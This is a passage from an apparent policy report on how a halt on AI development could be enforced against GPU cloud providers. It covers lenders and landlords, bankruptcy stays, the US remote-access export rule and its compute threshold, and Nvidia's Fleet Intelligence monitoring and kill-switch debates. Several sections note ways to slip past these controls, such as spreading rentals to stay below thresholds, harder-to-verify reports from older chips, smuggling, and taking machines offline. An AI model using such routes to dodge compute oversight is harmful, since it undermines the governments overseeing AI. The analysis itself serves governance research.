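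After a default, the borrower usually gets a chance to correct the problem before the lenders can seize anything. For example, a provision called an equity cure lets the borrower's owners put in more money to repair a failed financial test. If the problem isn't corrected, the lenders can accelerate the loan, which means demanding all of it at once. The 2026 agreement then adds a charge for early repayment. In the second year the charge is 2 per cent of the amount repaid, or $62 million on the full $3.1 billion, and in the third year it is 1 per cent. The first-year charge is normally larger, because it compensates lenders for lost interest.

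The lenders can also restrict the borrower's access to cash. Customers' payments go into designated accounts, and the agreement sets the order in which expenses and debts are paid from them. After a default, lenders can often take control of such accounts. A cloud that cannot pay for electricity or staff will soon stop operating, even if nobody repossesses its machines.

Lenders may prefer to take over the whole borrowing company. CoreWeave gave the lenders on an earlier loan a guarantee and a pledge in its *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023). Such pledges usually cover the parent's shares in the borrowing subsidiary. By taking the shares, lenders would gain the GPUs and the customer contracts together, without moving any servers.

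Lenders usually have to agree among themselves before they do any of this, typically by a majority weighted by how much each has lent, so one bank that supports a halt could not normally shut down a borrower alone. Investors can also trade CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan, so its lenders may change from month to month (CoreWeave).

Lenders often choose to renegotiate. CoreWeave and its lenders amended their 2024 agreement five times in less than 17 months. The second amendment included a limited waiver, meaning the lenders agreed not to enforce some of their rights.

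### Refusing new loans

A lender often has the most influence before it hands over the money. When the new US export rule appeared on 16 November, banks quickly stopped work on loans to Asian GPU companies. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* reported that bankers at five lenders were considering pulling out of or not joining a loan to the Singapore neocloud Aolani, and that some described the $480 million loan as dead. By late November, a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge was also delayed, and one bank had turned down a $372 million loan for the data-centre company Digital Halo (NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*).

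This happened much faster than an eviction or a repossession, but it affected machines that companies had not yet bought. Refusing new loans keeps a neocloud from growing but leaves its existing GPUs running. It could force a company to close only if the company needed a new loan to repay an old one. CoreWeave might be in that position because it has large repayments due in 2027.

Lenders can also add terms to new loans. GMI Cloud sought $300 million for chips that the Chinese company Tencent would use, and a proposed covenant would have made it repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* reported that lenders on other recent loans for Chinese customers' chips sought large termination fees and bigger upfront payments.

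Lenders could write a similar clause for a halt. It might require the borrower to switch off its machines when a named authority orders it to, and let it suspend loan payments while they are idle. Without the suspension, a clause that only demanded early repayment would punish the borrower for a stop it could not avoid. Lenders cannot impose such a clause on an existing loan, but borrowers often come back for changes or more money, as CoreWeave and Bridge have done, and lenders could ask for the clause then.

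### The delay in bankruptcy

A GPU cloud that expects to lose its machines can file for bankruptcy. In the United States, filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops most creditors from collecting debts or seizing property without the court's permission. The company's managers can usually keep the business running while they try to reorganise it. The law is meant to save businesses that are worth more operating than broken up and sold, but during an AI halt it could keep GPUs running for months.

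| Who wants to act | What has to wait | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Evicting the tenant for unpaid rent | Up to 120 days while the tenant decides whether to keep the lease, and the court can add 90 |
| Equipment lessor | Taking back the machines | Until the company gives up the lease or the court allows it, though payments generally resume after 60 days |
| Lender | Seizing the GPUs or cash | Until the court lifts the stay or the case ends |
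| Government enforcing a halt | Collecting fines | Generally no delay in enforcing the order itself |

The landlord and the lender can ask the court to act sooner. A lender might argue that the GPUs securing its loan are losing value and that the borrower is doing nothing to make up for the loss. The court may then order the borrower to pay the lender instead of letting the lender take the machines.

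US bankruptcy law generally makes an exception for governments, which can enforce public-safety and regulatory rules against a bankrupt company but cannot simply collect the money they are owed. An agency with legal power to order a shutdown would therefore be much better placed than any creditor, while one that relied on landlords or banks to act for it might have to wait with them. Other countries have their own rules, and a neocloud with sites in more than one country could face several courts.

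### Why lenders may want the machines on

A lender's collateral is worth most while it earns money. In the earlier example, a company owes $25 million on 1,000 H100s. If its lenders took over the GPUs and rented them out at $2 an hour each, the income after electricity, but before rent and wages, would repay the loan with interest in about 91 weeks. If they left the GPUs off, they would receive nothing while the chips lost value.

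A step-in right is the right to take over an asset and run it after a default. According to McNulty, xAI's lenders have one under a $5 billion loan that Morgan Stanley arranged in June 2025. If xAI defaults, they can take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until xAI's debt is repaid.

Suppose a halt covers AI developers but not the companies that rent out GPUs. If xAI obeyed, lost its income and defaulted, its lenders could let other customers use the whole cluster, which would keep running under a new operator. To prevent this, an order would have to apply to the hardware itself, whoever controls it.

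McNulty doubts that the lenders would want to use this right, because a big cluster is hard to run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, GPUs and their memory failed at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 would have about 50 failures a day. The people who know how to deal with the xAI cluster's particular faults work for xAI, and they might leave. The lenders could hire another cloud company to run the cluster, but it would need time to learn how.

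Smaller clusters have fewer failures, so lenders could find a replacement operator more easily. Lenders are also used to borrowers changing customers. One of CoreWeave's 2026 loans lets the company rent capacity to new customers when the original contracts end, under certain conditions (CoreWeave).

In the Megaspeed case, a secured creditor may have wanted the computing power for itself. Speedmatrix pledged some of its equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company, under a June 2024 agreement. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Alibaba was also reportedly one of Megaspeed's major customers. If Speedmatrix had defaulted before the United States put Apex and Megaspeed on the Entity List, Apex might have been able to claim machines that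 its parent was already using. The listing should make this much harder.

Large banks still have reason to obey a legal order. They have licences to protect, and Bridge's lenders tightened their terms when they saw a risk of breaking US law. The conflict is worst in a voluntary halt, because a lender can then legally insist on repayment.

### How many landlords and lenders there are

The big lenders are fairly easy to list. Thirteen banks arranged CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan, four investment firms lent to CoreWeave or xAI, and nine more institutions finance Asian data centres, for a total of 26. Some finance several borrowers. Crédit Agricole, for example, helped arrange CoreWeave's loan and lent to the Malaysian unit of Bridge's parent group.

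A single company, U.S. Bank's trust company, is the collateral agent for CoreWeave loans from 2023, 2024 and 2026, which means it holds the security on the lenders' behalf. Its records could help inspectors find many GPUs, but it would normally need the lenders' instructions before seizing any.

Nobody has counted the landlords and lenders behind the smaller clouds. The following estimate starts from the 183 companies that SemiAnalysis tracks beyond the 26 it rated first, and everything else in it is an assumption:

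| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Small clouds that rent space | 92 (half) | 146 (four-fifths) |
| Landlords used by each | 1 | 3 |
| Small clouds sharing each landlord | 4 | 2 |
| Landlords to reach | 23 | 219 |
| Small clouds with a loan or equipment lease | 92 (half) | 92 (half) |
| Small clouds sharing each lender or lessor | 3 | 1 |
| Lenders and lessors to reach | 31 | 92 |

There could therefore be more landlords than tenants. Landlords are still easier to reach in some ways, because a data centre cannot quickly move or change its name, and governments often know where it is. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 were operating by November 2026. It is drafting a law that would make operators disclose their locations, large customers, GPU imports and electricity use. No government has a comparable list of small GPU clouds.

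Lenders are probably fewer, but authorities in one country may have little influence over some of them. The group that lent to Bridge's parent in 2024 included China Merchants Bank and China Minsheng Bank, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bain-Owned Chindata’s Lenders Bank on Asia’s Data Center Boom* (2024). If China opposed a halt, these banks would have little reason to press a borrower to obey it.

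Landlords would be most useful as a second line of enforcement. In the earlier example, 209 companies that were each 99 per cent likely to comply had only a 12 per cent chance of all doing so. Suppose each company's landlord has a 90 per cent chance of cutting it off if it refuses. The chance that any one company keeps running falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of stopping them all rises to 81 per cent. This assumes that landlords know which tenants are refusing and decide independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

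### Owners without a landlord or lender

Some companies own their buildings, so no landlord can stop them if they want to carry on. Hyperscale Data, for example, mined Bitcoin at its Michigan site before it took on its neocloud tenant. In September 2026 it switched off all the mining machines, which it could do because it controlled both the site and the machines. Authorities could still ask such a company's electricity or network supplier to disconnect it, much as two network companies disconnected McColo.

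Other companies bought their GPUs with cash. If half of the 183 small clouds have no loan or equipment lease, a fifth to a half own their buildings, and owning a building is unrelated to borrowing or leasing equipment, about 18 to 46 would have no landlord, equipment lessor or lender. The true number may be lower, since a company that owns a data centre is more likely to have borrowed to build it.

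Marketplace hosts who keep their machines at home are the hardest to reach this way. A bank or landlord may have a claim on the house but is unlikely to know about the GPUs. The electricity company could cut the supply, but the whole household would lose power. A server with eight H200s, enough to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, might draw about 11 kilowatts, which would stand out on a household's electricity bill but not on a workshop's or an office building's.

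## How chip makers and export licences reach small clouds

Even an owner with no landlord or lender had to get its GPUs from a supplier. Most of the GPUs that small clouds rent out are Nvidia's, and US export law still applies to advanced chips after they leave the United States. In November 2026, the US government began using that law to control which customers foreign clouds may serve.

### The remote-access rule

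The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, three days after its release.

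Under the rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among these countries.

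The duty falls on anyone who holds the hardware, including a foreign data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American companies' data centres abroad get no exception. If an operator starts renting too much capacity to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs permission even though the chips haven't moved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This rule matters for a halt because it lets the government claim authority over how clouds use chips they already own.

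Suppliers must ask a data centre's operator whether its customers are restricted companies, and BIS expects them to keep records of the answers. If the operator can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. A small cloud that keeps its customers secret may therefore be unable to buy more chips.

These checks go further than the identity checks at GPU marketplaces because they also cover who owns the customer and whom the customer serves. An identity check alone could miss a permitted company that rents GPUs to train a model for a restricted one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that clouds' existing contracts may not entitle them to information about a customer's owners and clients.

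Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, though it is unclear exactly which arrangements qualify. Data centres that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The stated penalty would therefore affect a cloud's future deliveries more directly than the machines it already has.

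The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A local neocloud in Malaysia therefore needs a US licence to add advanced chips, even where an American competitor is exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

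Licences can also come with conditions. For certain chip sales to China, terms in the Federal Register require the recipient to check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A government preparing for a halt could add a condition that the buyer switch off the chips when ordered, but this would bind only buyers that need a licence.

### What 12 million units means in chips

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). For a single chip, this is roughly:

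TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. About 340 B200s would also reach it.

BIS counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a provider's total size doesn't decide whether it needs a licence. The table shows how much a data centre abroad could rent to them without one:

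| GPUs at the data centre, in H100s | Example of that size | Share it could rent to restricted companies |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Average Vast.ai host | All |
| 1,000 | The provider in the earlier cost example | 76% |
| 4,000 | Average of the smallest tracked companies | 19% |
| 23,000 | IREN in 2025 | 3.3% |

The examples only illustrate scale, since some of these companies have their machines in the United States or spread over several sites. A provider with fewer than 760 H100s in total can't cross the threshold unless BIS adds its capacity to that of another site.

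BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose a company rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million units. The company doesn't need a licence if the sites operate separately, but it does if they are linked, because the total is then 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers.

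It is less clear whether machines with different owners count as linked. Chutes, for instance, spreads requests over many hosts through one gateway, so its hosts might count. Two unrelated clouds that rent to the same customer probably don't, so a restricted company might stay below the threshold at each of several providers.

WilmerHale considers the threshold low, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule and has formally withdrawn it. But 760 H100s is a lot of hardware by the standards of a halt, enough to run 47 copies of a model that needs 16 GPUs. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they could also complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty, in about 38 days.

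### Why the rule is much narrower than a halt

The export rule limits who may use large amounts of computing power, but not what they may do with it, as a halt would. A cloud in Singapore can still run a dangerous model for a French customer on any number of GPUs. The rule doesn't cover clouds that operate only in the United States, because nobody is exporting their chips, so a halt there would need a different law.

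The rule doesn't require anyone to leave GPUs idle either. According to a CNBC report that Singh summarises in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, chip sellers were already looking for other buyers for GPUs meant for data centres with Chinese customers. The rule also lets restricted companies use any amount of computing power for AI systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

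BIS could in principle write a similar rule for a halt that treats running a banned model as the forbidden use. Clouds would find that rule harder to obey, because it is easier to check where a customer is headquartered than which model the customer is running.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS withdrew, would also have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. That requirement might have been useful in a halt that aims to stop every copy of a model.

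Other governments would have some reason to cooperate with a US-led halt based on chip exports. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This pressure would work best on countries that need more American chips and would have little effect on those that already have enough.

### Can the US regulate renting as an export?

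BIS's earlier guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, was that export rules don't apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had asked Congress for new powers in the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers covered remote access. The House passed the bill, but by late November it had been waiting in the Senate for more than ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again in the next one.

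BIS answers that it is formally regulating the chips and their final use, which export law has long allowed. It also claims that its October 2023 rules already banned many of these rentals, because those rules covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. BIS's argument seems weakest for chips that a foreign cloud bought legally and has never moved, since BIS has to describe a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware.

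A cloud company could challenge the rule in court, though US export law limits the usual grounds. A halt that relied on export law could face the same kind of objection that defeated the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, and a judge might suspend the halt during the case.

Many companies didn't wait for a court to decide. Some banks, for example, stopped work on Asian GPU loans. Even a legally doubtful rule can have a large effect if companies fear losing their supply of chips.

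### Nvidia's power over its customers

Nvidia can also refuse to sell to a cloud, and needs no new law to do so. In the summer of 2026 it began telling cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The condition applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia had already cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half that year.

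After the November rule, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly went further, telling neoclouds that they would get no more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies, even amounts far below the legal threshold. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the 51 per cent condition only orally. If the reports are right, a supplier worried about its own legal risk can be stricter than the government.

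Nvidia's demand that clouds install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is better documented. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes a 30 November press release in which Nvidia said it would require the software at all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia also promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide, which means asking clouds about their customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what will happen to clouds that refuse the software.

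Nvidia also influences neoclouds through its money. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for the industry. *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia held about $329 million of Nebius shares in June and began offering in July to rent back neoclouds' unused GPUs at a fixed rate. It may also guarantee up to $125 billion of a $500 billion financing scheme. These promises make banks more willing to lend to neoclouds, and at lower interest rates.

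If AI developers stopped renting GPUs during a halt, some neoclouds could use the rent-back offer to ask Nvidia to pay for the idle capacity. Nvidia could leave the machines off, which would make it easier for those neoclouds to comply, or look for other tenants to recover its money. The sum involved is almost seven times the highest earlier estimate of the cost of paying small providers to stay idle for a year. However, an investor who spoke to Gioino expected most of the benefit to go to OpenAI, SB Energy, CoreWeave and Nebius, none of which is a small provider.

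Events in November showed how much neoclouds depend on this support. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. CoreWeave's shares fell about 9 per cent that day and Nebius's fell 16 per cent, although Nebius had also published a weak forecast. Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that President Trump had called for his return and took credit for it.

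Nvidia doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of its guarantees during those eleven days or since. But lenders stayed nervous, as the continued fall in CoreWeave's bonds showed. A week later, Nvidia's conditions for supporting neoclouds outside the United States had changed to include the monitoring software.

Nvidia is unlikely to use this influence to support a voluntary halt. It makes money by selling chips, and its guarantees could cost it billions if customers stopped using those chips. Its new conditions followed pressure from Washington, and it announced the software requirement the day before Huang was due to answer questions from Congress. A government would probably have to order Nvidia to cut off clouds that ignored a halt.

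### What Fleet Intelligence can show

In May, NVIDIA (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way for operators to see and improve how their GPUs perform. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads data such as power use and how busy each GPU is, and sends it to an online service that Nvidia runs.

The software can also estimate where a GPU is. An earlier version measured how long signals took to travel over the network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the machine can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make a machine seem further away, but not closer.

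On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can also use cryptography to confirm that the components are genuine and their configuration is unaltered, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, work with the software but lack this check, so reports from many of the machines at small clouds may be easier to fake.

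Inspectors could use the data on how busy each GPU is to check that a provider had stopped work during a broad halt, though not to tell which model a busy GPU was running.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Nvidia hasn't set a deadline for the remaining neoclouds to install the software. Before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it. A marketplace host who buys a few gaming cards in a shop may never deal with Nvidia.

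### Future chips and installed chips

A cloud that loses its supply of new chips can keep using its old ones. In September 2026 a small provider could have bought an H200 server that runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, and neither Nvidia nor BIS can stop that server from working by blocking the provider's next purchase. Cutting off supply prevents a cloud from growing and makes it less competitive as newer chips come out, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

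Nvidia could also refuse to supply spare parts. GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 cluster failed at a rate of 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a provider that started with 1,000 GPUs and couldn't repair or replace any would still have 910 after a year and about 620 after five. It might well do better, since some failures can be repaired and it could buy second-hand parts.

Buyers can also get around a refusal to sell if they pay enough. TechRadar reports that a system of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally but $2.8 million in China in October 2026. During a halt, scarcity could create similar profits for smugglers. Some companies in Singapore and Malaysia already have experience of this trade. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes servers that the manufacturer shipped to a Malaysian customer and that reportedly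 turned up in Shanghai. Nvidia has since reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

### Switching chips off remotely

Fleet Intelligence can't switch a GPU off or change how it works, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia designed it that way to avoid suspicion that the company had built in a kill switch. If the software showed that a small cloud was ignoring a halt, somebody would still have to go to the building or persuade the owner to stop.

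A chip maker could build a remote shutdown into future chips in two main ways. One is a command that makes the chip stop, which an owner could block by disconnecting the machine from the internet. The other is to make the chip check for a valid digital permit and stop working when the permit expires, even if it is offline.

How quickly a permit-based halt takes effect depends on how long each permit lasts. If permits last 30 days and owners renew them at different times, refusing all renewals would stop about half the chips in 15 days and the rest by day 30. One-day permits would make the halt much faster, but a fault lasting more than a day at the organisation that issues them could then shut down everyone's AI systems, including those of hospitals and banks.

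Nvidia opposes any such feature. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Part of Nvidia's argument is about secret backdoors, and that part would not apply to a publicly documented permit system. But the security risk would remain. An attacker who stole the key used to sign permits could keep banned systems running, and one who could block renewals might shut down much of the world's AI.

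Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that the United States can disable. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding even tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Countries that worry about American control could buy from other manufacturers, which would weaken both the shutdown mechanism and the export controls.

The proposals in Congress have been more modest. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have security features and a way to verify their location. The AI Kill Switch Act, despite its name, would not put a switch in the hardware. Barnett and colleagues consider secure location reporting far from ready, and a secure remote shutdown would probably be even harder to build because it would also have to resist owners who want to keep their machines running.

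Even a perfect design would not affect existing chips unless their makers could add it through a software update that owners could not refuse.
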